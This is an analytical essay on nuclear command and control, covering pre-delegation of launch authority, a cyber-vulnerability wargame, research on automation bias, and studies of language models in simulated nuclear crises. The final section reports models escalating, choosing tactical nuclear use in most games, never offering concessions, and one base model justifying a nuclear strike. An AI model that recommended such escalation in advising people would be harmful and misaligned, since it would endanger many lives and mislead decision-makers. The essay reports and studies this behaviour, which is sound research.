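British missile submarines carry everything their crews need to launch. Pakistan, by contrast, appears to keep its weapons under tight central control in peacetime, some of them unassembled. If the Indian army mobilised, Pakistan would probably assemble its short-range Nasr missiles and prepare to move them towards the front. Officially, the crews would still need an order to fire, but Narang doubts that much would physically stop them from firing without one. Feroz Khan, a retired Pakistani brigadier, has suggested that this part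 of the force must fail deadly to deter India. A former commander of India's nuclear forces has suggested that India would try to block Pakistan's communications. That prospect gives Pakistan a reason to hand over control sooner.

Schneider argues that states accept fragile central control to prevent a rogue launch, but expects fear of cyberattack to push them towards alerts and pre-delegation. Control could therefore pass to the crews before anyone had attacked the network. The crews would then be handling live nuclear weapons, perhaps for the first time, during a frightening crisis.

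### A wargame with 580 players

In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) tested how people respond to such a fear. Over about two years they ran a wargame with 580 players in 115 teams, in places including the US Naval War College, a nuclear weapons laboratory, several universities, Norway and Argentina. Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of "Our State", with roles such as head of state and minister of defence.

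Our State and its neighbour, Other State, are equally strong and nuclear-armed. In the first scenario, Other State stirs up an uprising in a disputed region of Our State, sends in security forces, declares the region its own and says it will defend its territory by any means, including nuclear weapons. In the second, Other State invades, mobilises its nuclear forces and considers using them first. After each scenario, the team wrote a response plan, choosing from sixteen actions and explaining its aims, and each player answered a survey.

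The researchers randomly assigned each team a vulnerability, an exploit, both, or neither. Teams with a vulnerability learned that Other State had a cyber weapon against their NC3 that would probably work, would stop Our State from launching nuclear weapons for an unknown time, and had no clear remedy. Teams with an exploit had their own cyber weapon against Other State's NC3, described in nearly the same words.

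| Team had | Nuclear alert, first scenario | Nuclear use, second scenario | Cyberattack on enemy NC3, second scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 11% | 92% |
| Exploit only | 41% | 21% | 82% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | None | Just over 30% of all teams without an exploit put one in their plans anyway |
| Neither | 28% | None | As above |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, 9 percent of games included nuclear use, and every team that used nuclear weapons held an exploit. No team's plan gave fear of the vulnerability as a reason for using them. These results contradict the common prediction that a state afraid of losing control of its weapons will fire them while it can. Players tended to trust their exploit more than its description justified, and many of their plans paired it with conventional attacks on the enemy's nuclear forces.

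The vulnerability mostly made players more careful. Of those whose team had only the vulnerability, 60 percent in the first scenario and 48 percent in the second said it led to nuclear restraint. Their reasons were often practical. One player had "doubts" about whether the country's nuclear deterrent was real, and another thought the enemy's exploit would stop a launch. People who hold back because their weapons may not work also have a motive to find another way to make them work, and some teams tried to do so.

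In the milder first scenario, a team with both the exploit and the vulnerability planned to "separate part of our nuclear deterrence from our NC3 system". Lower-level commanders would have authority to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack or a successful attack on NC3, and the team would inform Other State of this.

Like North Korea's 2022 law, the order would let an attack on the command system alone set off a nuclear strike. With the network down, commanders would have to determine whether it had been attacked or had broken down, which the crews in Wyoming could not do at first in 2010.

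Other teams turned to automation. One team that had only the vulnerability wanted to disable part of its NC3 and bring it to "an autonomous level". Another planned to emphasise "dead hand orders" to deter a first strike. A third would "announce" that every nuclear site, including submarines, could launch in retaliation if the country suffered a nuclear attack or lost the war. The team itself put "announce" in quotation marks, so it may have been planning a bluff.

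These plans would be dangerous against an enemy that behaved like the teams that held exploits. Most of those teams attacked the enemy's NC3 in the second scenario, and many players thought this less likely to escalate the conflict than other military options, partly because it was covert. But an opponent might already have told its commanders to answer such an attack with nuclear weapons. A public warning might have deterred the attack, but the teams did not play against each other, so the game could not test this.

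### How far to trust the game

Schneider and colleagues deliberately made the cyber weapons unrealistically powerful. They wrote that such a capability would be unlikely unless a state had built a highly centralised NC3 with very few backups, and Lindsay, in a paper for the Nautilus Institute, stresses how hard it is to gain covert control of NC3 from a distance. The exaggerated threat strengthens the finding about first strikes, because a milder threat should be even less likely to provoke one. But it weakens the finding about decoupling, because a team that has just learned its weapons probably won't fire, and knows of no remedy, has few alternatives to decoupling.

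Delegation might not even have helped. The researchers did not tell the teams where the vulnerability was. A commander with the codes could bypass a vulnerability in the communication lines, but would be as helpless as the head of state if it was in the launch equipment.

The game also imposed no penalty on teams that decoupled their weapons. No umpire announced that a line had failed by accident or that a colonel had misread the orders, and nobody played the colonel. A real cabinet would hear objections from the officers who would have to run the scheme, so the game may overstate how readily leaders would adopt it. In defence of the game, the researchers point out that many players wrote conditional plans and saved their exploit for later, which suggests they were thinking beyond a single move.

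Teams used nuclear weapons in nine percent of at most 115 games, or about ten games, so the gap between 21 and 11 percent may reflect the choices of only a few teams. The contrast between teams with and without an exploit is firmer, since no team without one used nuclear weapons.

About 16 percent of the players called themselves nuclear experts and 15 percent cyber experts. Others were students, business people, diplomats and naval officers. In The Record's interview *Wargames director Jackie Schneider on why cyber is one of 'the most interesting scholarly puzzles'*, Schneider said that experts and non-experts respond to crises in much the same way but differ in the details. That is reassuring about the broad results but less so about pre-delegation, where safety depends on details such as which officers and weapons are included and what proof the officers need.

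The evidence on decoupling comes mainly from what teams wrote down. The article reports that many teams turned to pre-delegation or automation, but it gives no count and quotes only a few plans. Schneider told The Record that her games capture little of the conversation at the tables, so it is hard to know who objected or how seriously a team took its own proposal. The game is good evidence that intelligent people under pressure think of decoupling without prompting, but it doesn't show how often a government would do it.

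### The case for pre-delegation

Feaver and Geers set out the arguments a government would have to weigh before giving a commander this power. The always/never problem demands that nuclear weapons always work when ordered and never be used without authorization. Feaver and Geers add a third demand, that civilians control these weapons more closely than any others. Pre-delegation helps meet the first demand at some risk to the other two.

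The main benefit of pre-delegation is that killing the president or cutting communications no longer paralyses the forces. It is also on firmer legal ground than the alternatives. The president's advance instructions stand in for the order the president would presumably have given, so a commander who follows them is obeying the president rather than seizing power. Succession could hand the decision to a cabinet member who has never studied the war plans, and automatic transfer of command to the military might not survive a Supreme Court challenge. The president can also make the conditions for pre-delegation as narrow or as broad as seems wise, and can take the power back once communications return.

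Feaver and Geers also argue that communications able to survive every imaginable attack would be ruinously expensive, if anyone could build them, while pre-delegation is "essentially free". That is true of the budget, but it leaves out the damage a mistaken launch could do. A government can also make its communications much better without making them perfect. In *The Balance of Control and Vulnerability* (2026), a Texas National Security Review podcast interview, Schneider suggested that a state that trusts only a few people with nuclear decisions could still build many different routes for their messages.

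Edelman (2026), in *The Three-Body Problem*, shares the fear of decapitation that motivates supporters of pre-delegation. A former US undersecretary of defense, he thinks Russian and Chinese weapons have revived a danger that Washington last took seriously in the early 1980s. His remedies are mobile command posts and regular rehearsals in which the government's most senior officials practice carrying on after an attack. He would announce the rehearsals so that adversaries know about them. Unlike pre-delegation, these measures are meant to keep alive someone entitled to decide. They need steady funding and attention, which Edelman says presidents have tended to provide only after a scare.

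### The case against

Pre-delegation has to work when the commander cannot reach anyone else, so the commander must already hold everything needed to issue a valid launch order. Feaver and Geers conclude that a commander with this power can make an unauthorised order look authorised to everyone further down the chain.

The codes normally used to check a launch order show a missile crew only that it came from someone able to send one. That is enough for a presidential order, because the president may order a launch at any time. But a commander may do so only under certain conditions, and a crew in an underground capsule has little way of knowing whether those conditions hold.

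The remaining safeguard is the commander's integrity. The military works hard to ensure it, but an honest officer can still understand the job differently from the president. General Curtis LeMay, who ran Strategic Air Command, told a presidential commission in 1957 that if he saw Soviet bombers massing for an attack, he would destroy them before they took off. He seems to have believed he had the authority to do so. Feaver and Geers warn that such gaps between what leaders and officers think the policy is tend to widen over time. Officers may also feel pressure to use weapons they are about to lose, even when a civilian leader would accept the loss to keep a war small.

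Careful wording can only help so much, because instructions that are too specific will not fit the attack that comes, and loose ones leave too much to the commander. In 1958, in peacetime and with no deadline measured in minutes, the State and Defense Departments agreed on a draft of Eisenhower's instructions. His aide Mr. Gray later described it as too broad, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conference with the President*. The draft would have allowed attacks on any part of the Soviet and Chinese forces, without restriction.

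An adversary has to know something about pre-delegation to be deterred by it, but one who knows too much can look for ways to defeat it. American presidents are supposed to publish their delegations of authority in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal, but they never did so for nuclear weapons. When the first papers on Eisenhower's instructions came out in 1998, the White House refused to comment, while other sources told the *Los Angeles Times* that some elements of pre-delegation still existed (*Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*).

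Feaver and Geers find the case much stronger for defensive weapons, such as the nuclear-tipped missiles once meant to shoot down bombers. Those had to be fired within a very short time and would have exploded mostly over the United States and Canada, so a mistake was less likely to start a wider war. Few weapons in today's arsenals fit that description, and the argument applies better to measures that stay inside a state's own networks.

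### Getting the authority back

The authority Eisenhower gave commanders to use nuclear weapons lapsed once they could reach the president or a successor. In instructions published by the Office of the Historian, the Joint Chiefs called this delegation an emergency measure, necessary because an attack might disrupt communications. But communications also failed without an attack, and Admiral Harry Felt, the head of Pacific Command, was out of reach for some part of every day. During such an outage, an attack was the only other condition for a commander to have the authority to use nuclear weapons.

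Feaver and Geers expect that authority would be difficult to return in a fast-moving crisis. A cyberattack would make it harder. Suppose a commander has received the codes because the president no longer trusts the network, and a message then arrives over that network saying that the president is alive and cancelling the authority. The message could be genuine, or the intruder could have sent it to prevent retaliation. If the commander obeys every such message, the intruder can easily disarm the force, but if the commander ignores them all, the delegation becomes permanent.

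A separate recall channel would help, provided it shared no equipment with the main network and the commander had rehearsed with it. It would also help if delegated authority expired after a set number of hours unless someone renewed it. This would limit how long a forgotten or mistaken delegation could do harm, although an enemy who learned the expiry time could cut communications and wait for the authority to lapse.

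Even after the permission was cancelled, a commander who had seen the codes could still use them until someone changed the locks. That could take a long time with missiles spread over thousands of square miles or submarines at sea. Some commanders would also regain contact before others, so a president might be negotiating a ceasefire while one commander, still cut off, prepared to retaliate under orders that nobody had been able to withdraw.

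### Replacing the commander with software

A program that follows fixed rules will apply the president's conditions as written, and engineers can test it beforehand against thousands of hypothetical attacks. It would not depart from those conditions, as an officer might, out of ambition, fear of losing his missiles, or a view of his own authority like LeMay's. Automation therefore removes a real risk for a government that mainly worries about a disloyal or impatient officer.

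But the program would also have to be able to issue a valid launch order, so anyone who controlled it could make an unauthorised order look authorised. Eisenhower knew which commanders he was trusting, whereas a president who relied on software would be trusting whoever could switch it on, as well as the people who wrote it, maintained it and supplied its data, most of whom the president would never meet. In the Texas National Security Review interview, Schneider raised this concern about AI in particular, because a bad actor could influence both the algorithm and the data it learns from.

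Human commanders also make mistakes separately. If one of seven officers misread the situation, the other six might not, whereas seven copies of a program given the same false data would all reach the same wrong answer. An officer might also notice something not covered by the instructions, such as a commercial radio station still broadcasting from a capital that the instruments showed as destroyed.

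The wargame teams that chose automation gave computers more authority because they were worried about a weakness in their computers. Schneider and colleagues describe this as trading uncertainty about the network for a perhaps misplaced certainty in autonomous launch. Automation removes the need for a link to the president, but the system still depends on its sensors and its own code. An intruder who previously could only have prevented a launch might now be able to cause one.

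Software could instead restrict the commander. A lock might open only when instruments had registered nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with the leadership, and the commander would then decide whether to fire. A rogue commander could not fire in peacetime, and a software fault could not launch a missile by itself. But an intruder who tampered with the instruments might keep the lock shut during a real attack, so retaliation would again depend on equipment the leaders distrusted. Technicians could still try to open the lock by hand if the weapons survived, whereas nobody can recall a missile launched by mistake.

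## Automation bias and the evidence for it

Most plans for AI in nuclear warning keep a person between the software and the weapons, assuming that the person will catch the software's mistakes. Officers did catch the false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983, because they checked other evidence and trusted it over the display. Automation bias is the opposite tendency, to follow a machine's output, or its lack of an alert, when other available evidence contradicts it.

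Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. An officer makes an error of commission by reporting an attack because the software indicates one, even though the radars show nothing. An officer makes an error of omission by ignoring odd radar readings because no alarm has sounded. A cyberattack could exploit either tendency by planting a false alarm or suppressing a real one.

Following a machine is often reasonable. If a warning system has been right 99 times in 100 and an officer has no other evidence, the officer should believe it, even though it will sometimes be wrong. Reliance becomes bias when it exceeds what the system's accuracy and the other evidence justify. Complacency is a lapse of attention, in which an operator stops checking the other instruments because the machine seems to be working well. A biased operator may check them and still follow the machine. Because the resulting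 mistakes can look identical, many experiments cannot distinguish complacency from bias.

People can also trust machines too little. Algorithm aversion means rejecting a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is better than one's own judgement. False alarms often lead people to stop using an aid, according to the research summary in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of how language models handle the output of other software. Reducing a warning crew's automation bias would not be a success if the crew then dismissed warnings of a real attack.

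### A cockpit with an unreliable assistant

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on research with fellow psychologist Kathleen Mosier, describes one of the founding experiments. Eighty students each flew eight short simulated flights. While steering with a joystick, they had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on the map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Skitka told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right.

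Across 100 events, the aid missed six and gave a false instruction on another six. The average number of correct responses was as follows:

| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid reported correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that the aid missed | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 on which the aid gave a false instruction | 2.1 | About 6 (inferred from the totals) |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

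Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while those without it missed 0.18. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six false instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six, although the correct reading was on the same screen. They thought the aid could be wrong, guessing on average that it was about 82 percent reliable, when the true figure was 94 percent.

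The aid still improved the total score, so an organisation that looked only at averages would install it. Nuclear warning is a harder case because some errors are far worse than others. Slightly better performance on thousands of ordinary days matters little if operators follow the system on the one day it falsely reports an attack.

Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that professional airline pilots also made these errors when given similar opportunities in simulated flights in modern computerised cockpits. When the pilots later explained their decisions, they tended to "remember" confirming signals that had never appeared. An officer with a similar false memory might sincerely tell a president that a second sensor had confirmed an attack.

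### Why people defer

Researchers have proposed several causes of automation bias, and the evidence for them is uneven. Skitka's study gives little support to one of them, that people with heavy workloads rely on the aid to save effort. Her students found the task equally hard with and without the aid, and those who thought it easy tended to obey more false instructions.

Experiments conflict on whether people defer to AI more under time pressure, which leaves them less time to check its output. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, concludes that the effect may depend on the task. The difficulty of checking may matter more than the deadline. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more to an AI's output when it is harder to confirm independently. An officer can compare one satellite's report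 with one radar screen fairly quickly, but could hardly retrace how a program had combined data from hundreds of sensors into a single estimate.

People seem to become less vigilant when they share responsibility with a machine. In Skitka's experiment, students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds. This is only a correlation, and students who had already stopped watching might have justified it to themselves by deciding that the aid was responsible.

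A good record can have a powerful effect. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust. Of the remaining forty, twelve were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the right category:

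| Radiologists' experience | When the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even experts followed incorrect suggestions after seeing only ten correct ones, although experience reduced the effect. The suggestions did not come from a real AI and were wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate, so the figures do not predict error rates in practice.

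Early-warning systems have a much longer record than ten suggestions. They have correctly reported no attack on nearly every day for decades. That record is weak evidence that they would detect an attack, because there was none to detect. An operator could still easily take it as proof of reliability, and so be slow to question a screen that shows no attack.

### An aircraft-spotting test in nine countries

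The largest study with a military task is Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). It surveyed about 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own military or to an adversary. After five practice rounds, they completed ten more in which some of the features were hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to look at each image.

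Participants gave an answer and then, in most rounds, received a suggestion from an AI or a human analyst. They could then change their answer. The suggestion was right or wrong at random. The text described the adviser either as having had "extensive testing and training" or as still being tested.

How often participants changed an answer after AI advice depended on how much they knew about AI. Horowitz and Kahn combined knowledge, familiarity and experience into one index. They estimated that participants with the least background in AI had a 20 percent chance of changing an answer, compared with 25 percent for those in the middle and 16 percent for those with the most. They compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it.

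Participants' confidence in their own ability also mattered. Those who got every practice round wrong changed their answers over 25 percent of the time after AI advice, compared with 18 percent of the time for those with perfect practice scores. Describing the AI as well tested made people more likely to follow it, but mainly if they already trusted AI.

The curve measures how often people changed their minds, which is different from bias because someone who drops a wrong answer after good advice has used the AI well. A further analysis measured the share of changes that were for the better. Among participants with poor practice scores, that share rose from about 50 percent to nearly 70 percent as their background in AI increased. Knowledge of AI therefore seems to help people tell good advice from bad. However, few participants were near the top of the scale, and only 25 people answered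 both quiz questions about AI correctly.

If the curve holds for soldiers, a short course on AI could make them rely on AI more than no course would. But Horowitz and Kahn compared different people at one time and did not follow anyone through training.

### Officers and cadets

*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about AI for strategic decisions. Lushenko varied the AI's features to see which ones raised the officers' trust. They trusted it more when its purpose was non-lethal, when it was more precise, and when it was subject to some human control and international oversight. Lushenko takes this as evidence against the claim that soldiers defer to machines uncritically. But the survey recorded attitudes, not behaviour, and Skitka's students obeyed their aid despite having a fairly low opinion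 of it.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, observed behaviour instead. In May 2025 they gave the aircraft-spotting test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the nine-country study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They then looked at the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's answer.

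Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of these rounds, and the public in 9.0 percent. Those percentages include rounds in which the AI was right. After adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores, Kahn and colleagues estimated that when the AI was wrong, cadets followed it 8.3 percent of the time and the public 18.2 percent. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for a less tested one, while the young adults in the comparison group hardly distinguished between them.

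Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of rounds, and conclude that people discount good advice more readily than they accept bad advice. The 45 percent figure is doubtful because it probably includes people who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues say they counted only advice that contradicted a participant's first answer, but their analysis covers 516 cadet rounds. That is nearly all the rounds in which cadets would have received any AI advice, which come to about 519 (236 cadets, five easier rounds each, with AI advice in 44 percent of rounds).

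This problem does not undermine the finding about wrong advice, but the cause of that finding is unclear. West Point teaches its cadets about AI. The cadets also took the test three years after the public did and were better at recognising aircraft, with practice scores of 77 percent against the public's 52 percent. The statistical adjustment accounts for the difference in practice scores but cannot account for the difference in dates. The cadets' result is also based on only 20 errors. The test could not detect errors of omission, because participants could correct themselves only if they received advice.

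### Doctors and language models

The best recent evidence on advice from language models comes from medicine. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six suggestions.

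Doctors who received error-free suggestions scored 84.9 percent on diagnostic reasoning, and those whose suggestions contained planted errors scored 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. If the whole gap came from the three altered cases, the second group scored about 28 points lower on each. About 70 percent of participants chose to consult the AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

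The course did not eliminate automation bias in these doctors, but it may have reduced it. The trial could not test this because it had no untrained group for comparison. The doctors also had more than twelve minutes per case, which is longer than a president would have to consider a launch under attack, and they could look things up elsewhere.

### The Patriot shootings and Iran Air 655

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three people. Breaking Defense reports eleven Patriot launches in all. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (Depp and Scharre, 2024) notes that humans were in the loop in both shootdowns but did not fully understand the system and were not effectively in control of it.

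The Army had set up the Patriot for heavy missile attacks, where an automatic mode makes sense because there is no time for discussion. But the coalition soon controlled the skies, so the assumptions behind that mode no longer held. According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, which draws on a 2005 Defense Science Board report, the soldiers were by then unable to question the sensor data.

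The shootings are good evidence that a human in the loop may approve a machine's mistake. They are weaker evidence of automation bias, which requires that the crews had contrary evidence and set it aside. A crew with no practical way to check a report has a different problem. *Machine Failing* (2024) blames many military accidents on the way armed forces buy software. If developers hear from operators only in the last stage of testing, it is too late to fix a confusing display. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist with more than 35 years of work on air defence, put more weight on training. Hawley argued that an automated system becomes "a de facto fully automated system" in the hands of a poorly trained crew. Both explanations could be true. Two shootings also can't establish an error rate, since nobody has published how often crews correctly overruled the Patriot.

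The opposite mistake had killed far more people on 3 July 1988, when the American cruiser USS Vincennes, while fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 with 290 people aboard. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. The ship's data also showed the airliner climbing, while crew members reported that it was descending towards them.

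Kahn and colleagues treat the case as an example of algorithm aversion. That would mean the crew knew what the computer showed but trusted their own judgement more. They may instead have misread the display because they expected an attack. In either case, accurate data did not prevent the disaster, so better sensors and AI would not be enough to prevent another like it. Responding with an order for navy crews to trust the computer would have made mistakes like the Patriot shootings more likely.

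Agahi cites the February 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which killed more than 150 people, as a warning about relying on AI assessments without checking the intelligence behind them. To establish automation bias, an investigator would have to know what the AI had reported about the school and what contrary evidence the officers had.

### Which remedies work

Skitka's second experiment tested several remedies with 144 students in the same simulated cockpit. One group received the usual instructions, which mentioned that they could check the aid against the gauges. Skitka told a second group that they must check it, and taught a third about automation bias and how to avoid it. The first group made an average of 3.84 errors of commission out of six, the second 3.31, and the third 2.59. Only the lesson on bias made a statistically significant difference. Adding the word "Verify" to every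 instruction from the aid had no effect.

None of this reduced errors of omission. That is plausible because a trained person can check a false instruction but has no cue to check anything when the system issues no alert. Training officers about automation bias may therefore protect better against a planted false alarm than against a suppressed real one.

A second reviewer did not help either. Half the teams were pairs, and Skitka, Mosier and Burdick report in the published version that the pairs made both kinds of error as often as people working alone. The co-pilot was also doing multiplication problems, to imitate a real co-pilot's workload, so a reviewer without other duties might have performed better. But both students were looking at the same screen. Strategic Air Command's call to NORAD in June 1980 was useful because NORAD had its own information from the sensors. A second reviewer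 is probably much more useful with a separate source of evidence.

The evidence that accountability reduces automation bias is mixed. Mosier and colleagues told some pilots that they would have to account for their performance, and this made no significant difference. Pilots who felt accountable, regardless of what they had been told, checked more and made fewer errors, but careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable in the first place.

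*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations of an AI's answers do not reliably reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong answers. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations help when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. For example, if an explanation named the two satellites behind a warning, an officer could call the ground station to check it. A fluent paragraph about why an adversary had decided to strike would be much harder to check in the time available.

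Depp and Scharre also suggest that the wording of a software report could affect how an analyst responds. Software that detects a missile being fuelled could report "fueling" or "preparing to launch". "Fueling" describes what the software detected and might prompt the analyst to look for more evidence, while "preparing to launch" is a conclusion that may be wrong. Their suggestion is sensible, but they cite no test of it.

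Showing users how confident a machine is has helped in at least one trial. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors assessed six cases with suggestions from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. Half the doctors also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical confidence rating with a red, amber or green light. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other doctors, though the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points. The trial cannot show which part of the display helped.

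The ratings in that trial were averaged from three language models of different families. Doctors' case notes are not under attack, but an intruder in a warning network might feed the same false data to all three models, and the light would then wrongly show green. Depp and Scharre raise the possibility of requiring two AI systems with different algorithms and training data. That would protect against a flaw in one system, but not against false data fed to both.

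Asking people to decide before they see the machine's answer also reduces over-reliance, according to *Trusting the Tool*. But everyone in the two aircraft-spotting studies answered first, and some still switched from a right answer to a wrong one. Warning crews could use this method with little effort by recording their own confidence from the sensor data before seeing an AI's estimate. They would have to do this within the first four minutes, and they would need to keep practising on unprocessed data to do it well.

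### From warning crews to a president

Students, pilots, radiologists and doctors have all followed bad advice from machines, so it would be surprising if nuclear officers never did, though these cases don't show how often they would. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that the size and persistence of the bias appear to vary with the task, the display and how accountable people are.

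The experiments apply best to warning crews because they, like Skitka's students, watch screens for rare events and have other instruments to consult. Even occasional deference to an automated monitor would matter in their work. In the earlier invented example, a monitor raised 990 real alarms and about 10,000 false ones. If an officer checks every alarm against independent evidence, accepts all the real ones and wrongly accepts 1 in 100 of the false ones, 91 percent of the accepted alarms are real. If the officer accepts one alarm in ten without checking, close to the rate at which cadets followed wrong advice, and checks the rest as before, that figure falls to 48 percent.

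A president would face a different task from the one Horowitz and Kahn tested. They chose a task for fairly junior military personnel, and say White House elites would not perform it. Their participants made ten quick judgements about pictures, which had visible features they could check. A president would make one decision, with no practice rounds and perhaps no way to check the warning.

The president might also never see any AI output and only hear the STRATCOM commander's briefing, in which a software error would appear as the commander's assessment. Hearing it from a person would give the president little protection against the error. In the nine-country study, well-tested human analysts persuaded people slightly more often than well-tested AI did, and cadets responded almost equally to both. A president who distrusted computers might therefore accept a computer's conclusion if the commander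 presented it.

High stakes could instead make crews less prone to automation bias. Horowitz and Kahn cite research in which people grew more cautious about algorithms as decisions became more serious, and Cold War officers were generally slow to believe nuclear alarms. Participants in these experiments risked nothing worse than a low score, so the results cannot show how much that caution would offset the bias. Caution about alarms also does not help with errors of omission, in which the software misses an attack and the crew, relying on it, does not alert the president.

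The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* proposes testing AI systems with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure. STRATCOM could do this with its own crews, using both false alarms and simulated attacks that the AI misses, and would learn more about those crews than it could from any study of students. Testing a president this way would be much harder.

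## What AI systems advise in simulated crises

The harm automation bias could do in a crisis depends on what the machine recommends. Since 2024, researchers have tested language models in simulated crises by having them lead imaginary states, stand in for a team of officials, or answer a single question as advisers. The models often escalate, but the rate depends heavily on the test's design.

### The 2024 simulations

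In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) simulated eight imaginary nations over 14 days, with the same language model running all eight. Each day a nation could send messages and take up to three other actions from a list of 27, which ranged from trade talks to a full nuclear attack. A separate model then described the consequences. Some simulations began neutrally, some after one nation had invaded another, and some after one had carried out a cyberattack on another. Rivera and colleagues ran each of five models ten times from each starting point.

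| Model | Violent but non-nuclear actions | Nuclear actions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0 to 0.1% | None |
| Claude 2.0 | 0 to 0.3% | None |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.6 to 2.0% | 0.1 to 0.2% |
| Llama-2-Chat | 2.6 to 4.8% | 0.1 to 0.2% |
| GPT-4-Base | 5.4 to 6.4% | 6.7 to 7.1% |

The ranges cover the three starting points. GPT-4-Base is GPT-4 before it was trained to follow instructions and avoid harm. Its output once justified a nuclear attack with the words "We have it! Let's use it."

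Rivera and colleagues also scored each day's actions by severity. Every model escalated at the start, and none significantly de-escalated over the two weeks. In some runs of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the score jumped by more than half in a single day, with no predictable pattern. All the models built up their armed forces, although disarmament was an available action. Starting with a cyberattack made no consistent difference, as average scores were somewhat higher than with the neutral start for GPT-4 and Llama-2-Chat and somewhat lower for GPT-3.5 and Claude 2.0.

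That study had no human players. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared human experts with language models in a wargame about a clash between American and Chinese vessels near Taiwan. The 214 national-security experts played in 48 teams, and GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulated such teams, with 80 games for each version of the set-up. Teams first advised the president on rules for firing, including how to use a new AI-enabled weapon. They were then told that the weapon had misfired and caused Chinese casualties, and they planned a response to China's reaction. The game had no nuclear options.

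GPT-3.5 showed no statistically significant difference from the experts in how often it chose 16 of the 21 possible actions. The same was true of 10 actions for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. This count treats every action as equally important, so a model can resemble the experts on most actions but differ on one that could start a war. GPT-3.5 had the most matches, but it was also more likely than the other two models to open fire on Chinese vessels and to let the AI weapon fire by itself.

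In the simulated discussions, the imaginary officials made short statements and rarely disagreed, even when told to debate. Describing every member of a team as a strict pacifist, or as an aggressive sociopath, did not significantly change what the team did. With those models, at least, a commander could not have got a real second opinion by asking for the view of a more cautious adviser.

### Newer models in nuclear crises

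Developers replaced all of those models long ago, so the 2024 results are mainly of historical interest. Three 2026 studies tested newer models on nuclear decisions, and their results differ widely.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed rivals loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. The models played 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities.

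Payne reports that 95 percent of the games involved some use of tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for military targets. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because the simulation randomly made some nuclear moves more extreme to imitate accidents. No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list, even when it was losing. Nuclear threats seldom worked, since opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of the moves at or above the level of nuclear signalling.

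The 95 percent figure makes nuclear use sound more routine than it was. It counts every game in which either side reached the level of a limited nuclear strike or higher, and two of the higher options are threats against cities without firing a weapon. Payne mentions only three such threats made before a nuclear strike, so including them probably inflates the figure only a little. Counting by game has a larger effect, because one move at that level or higher in up to forty turns is enough for a game to count. The two sides made about 650 choices across all the games. Payne lists 28 at this level that were followed by another turn. Even if both sides had also made one on the last turn of every game, the total would be about 11 percent of choices.

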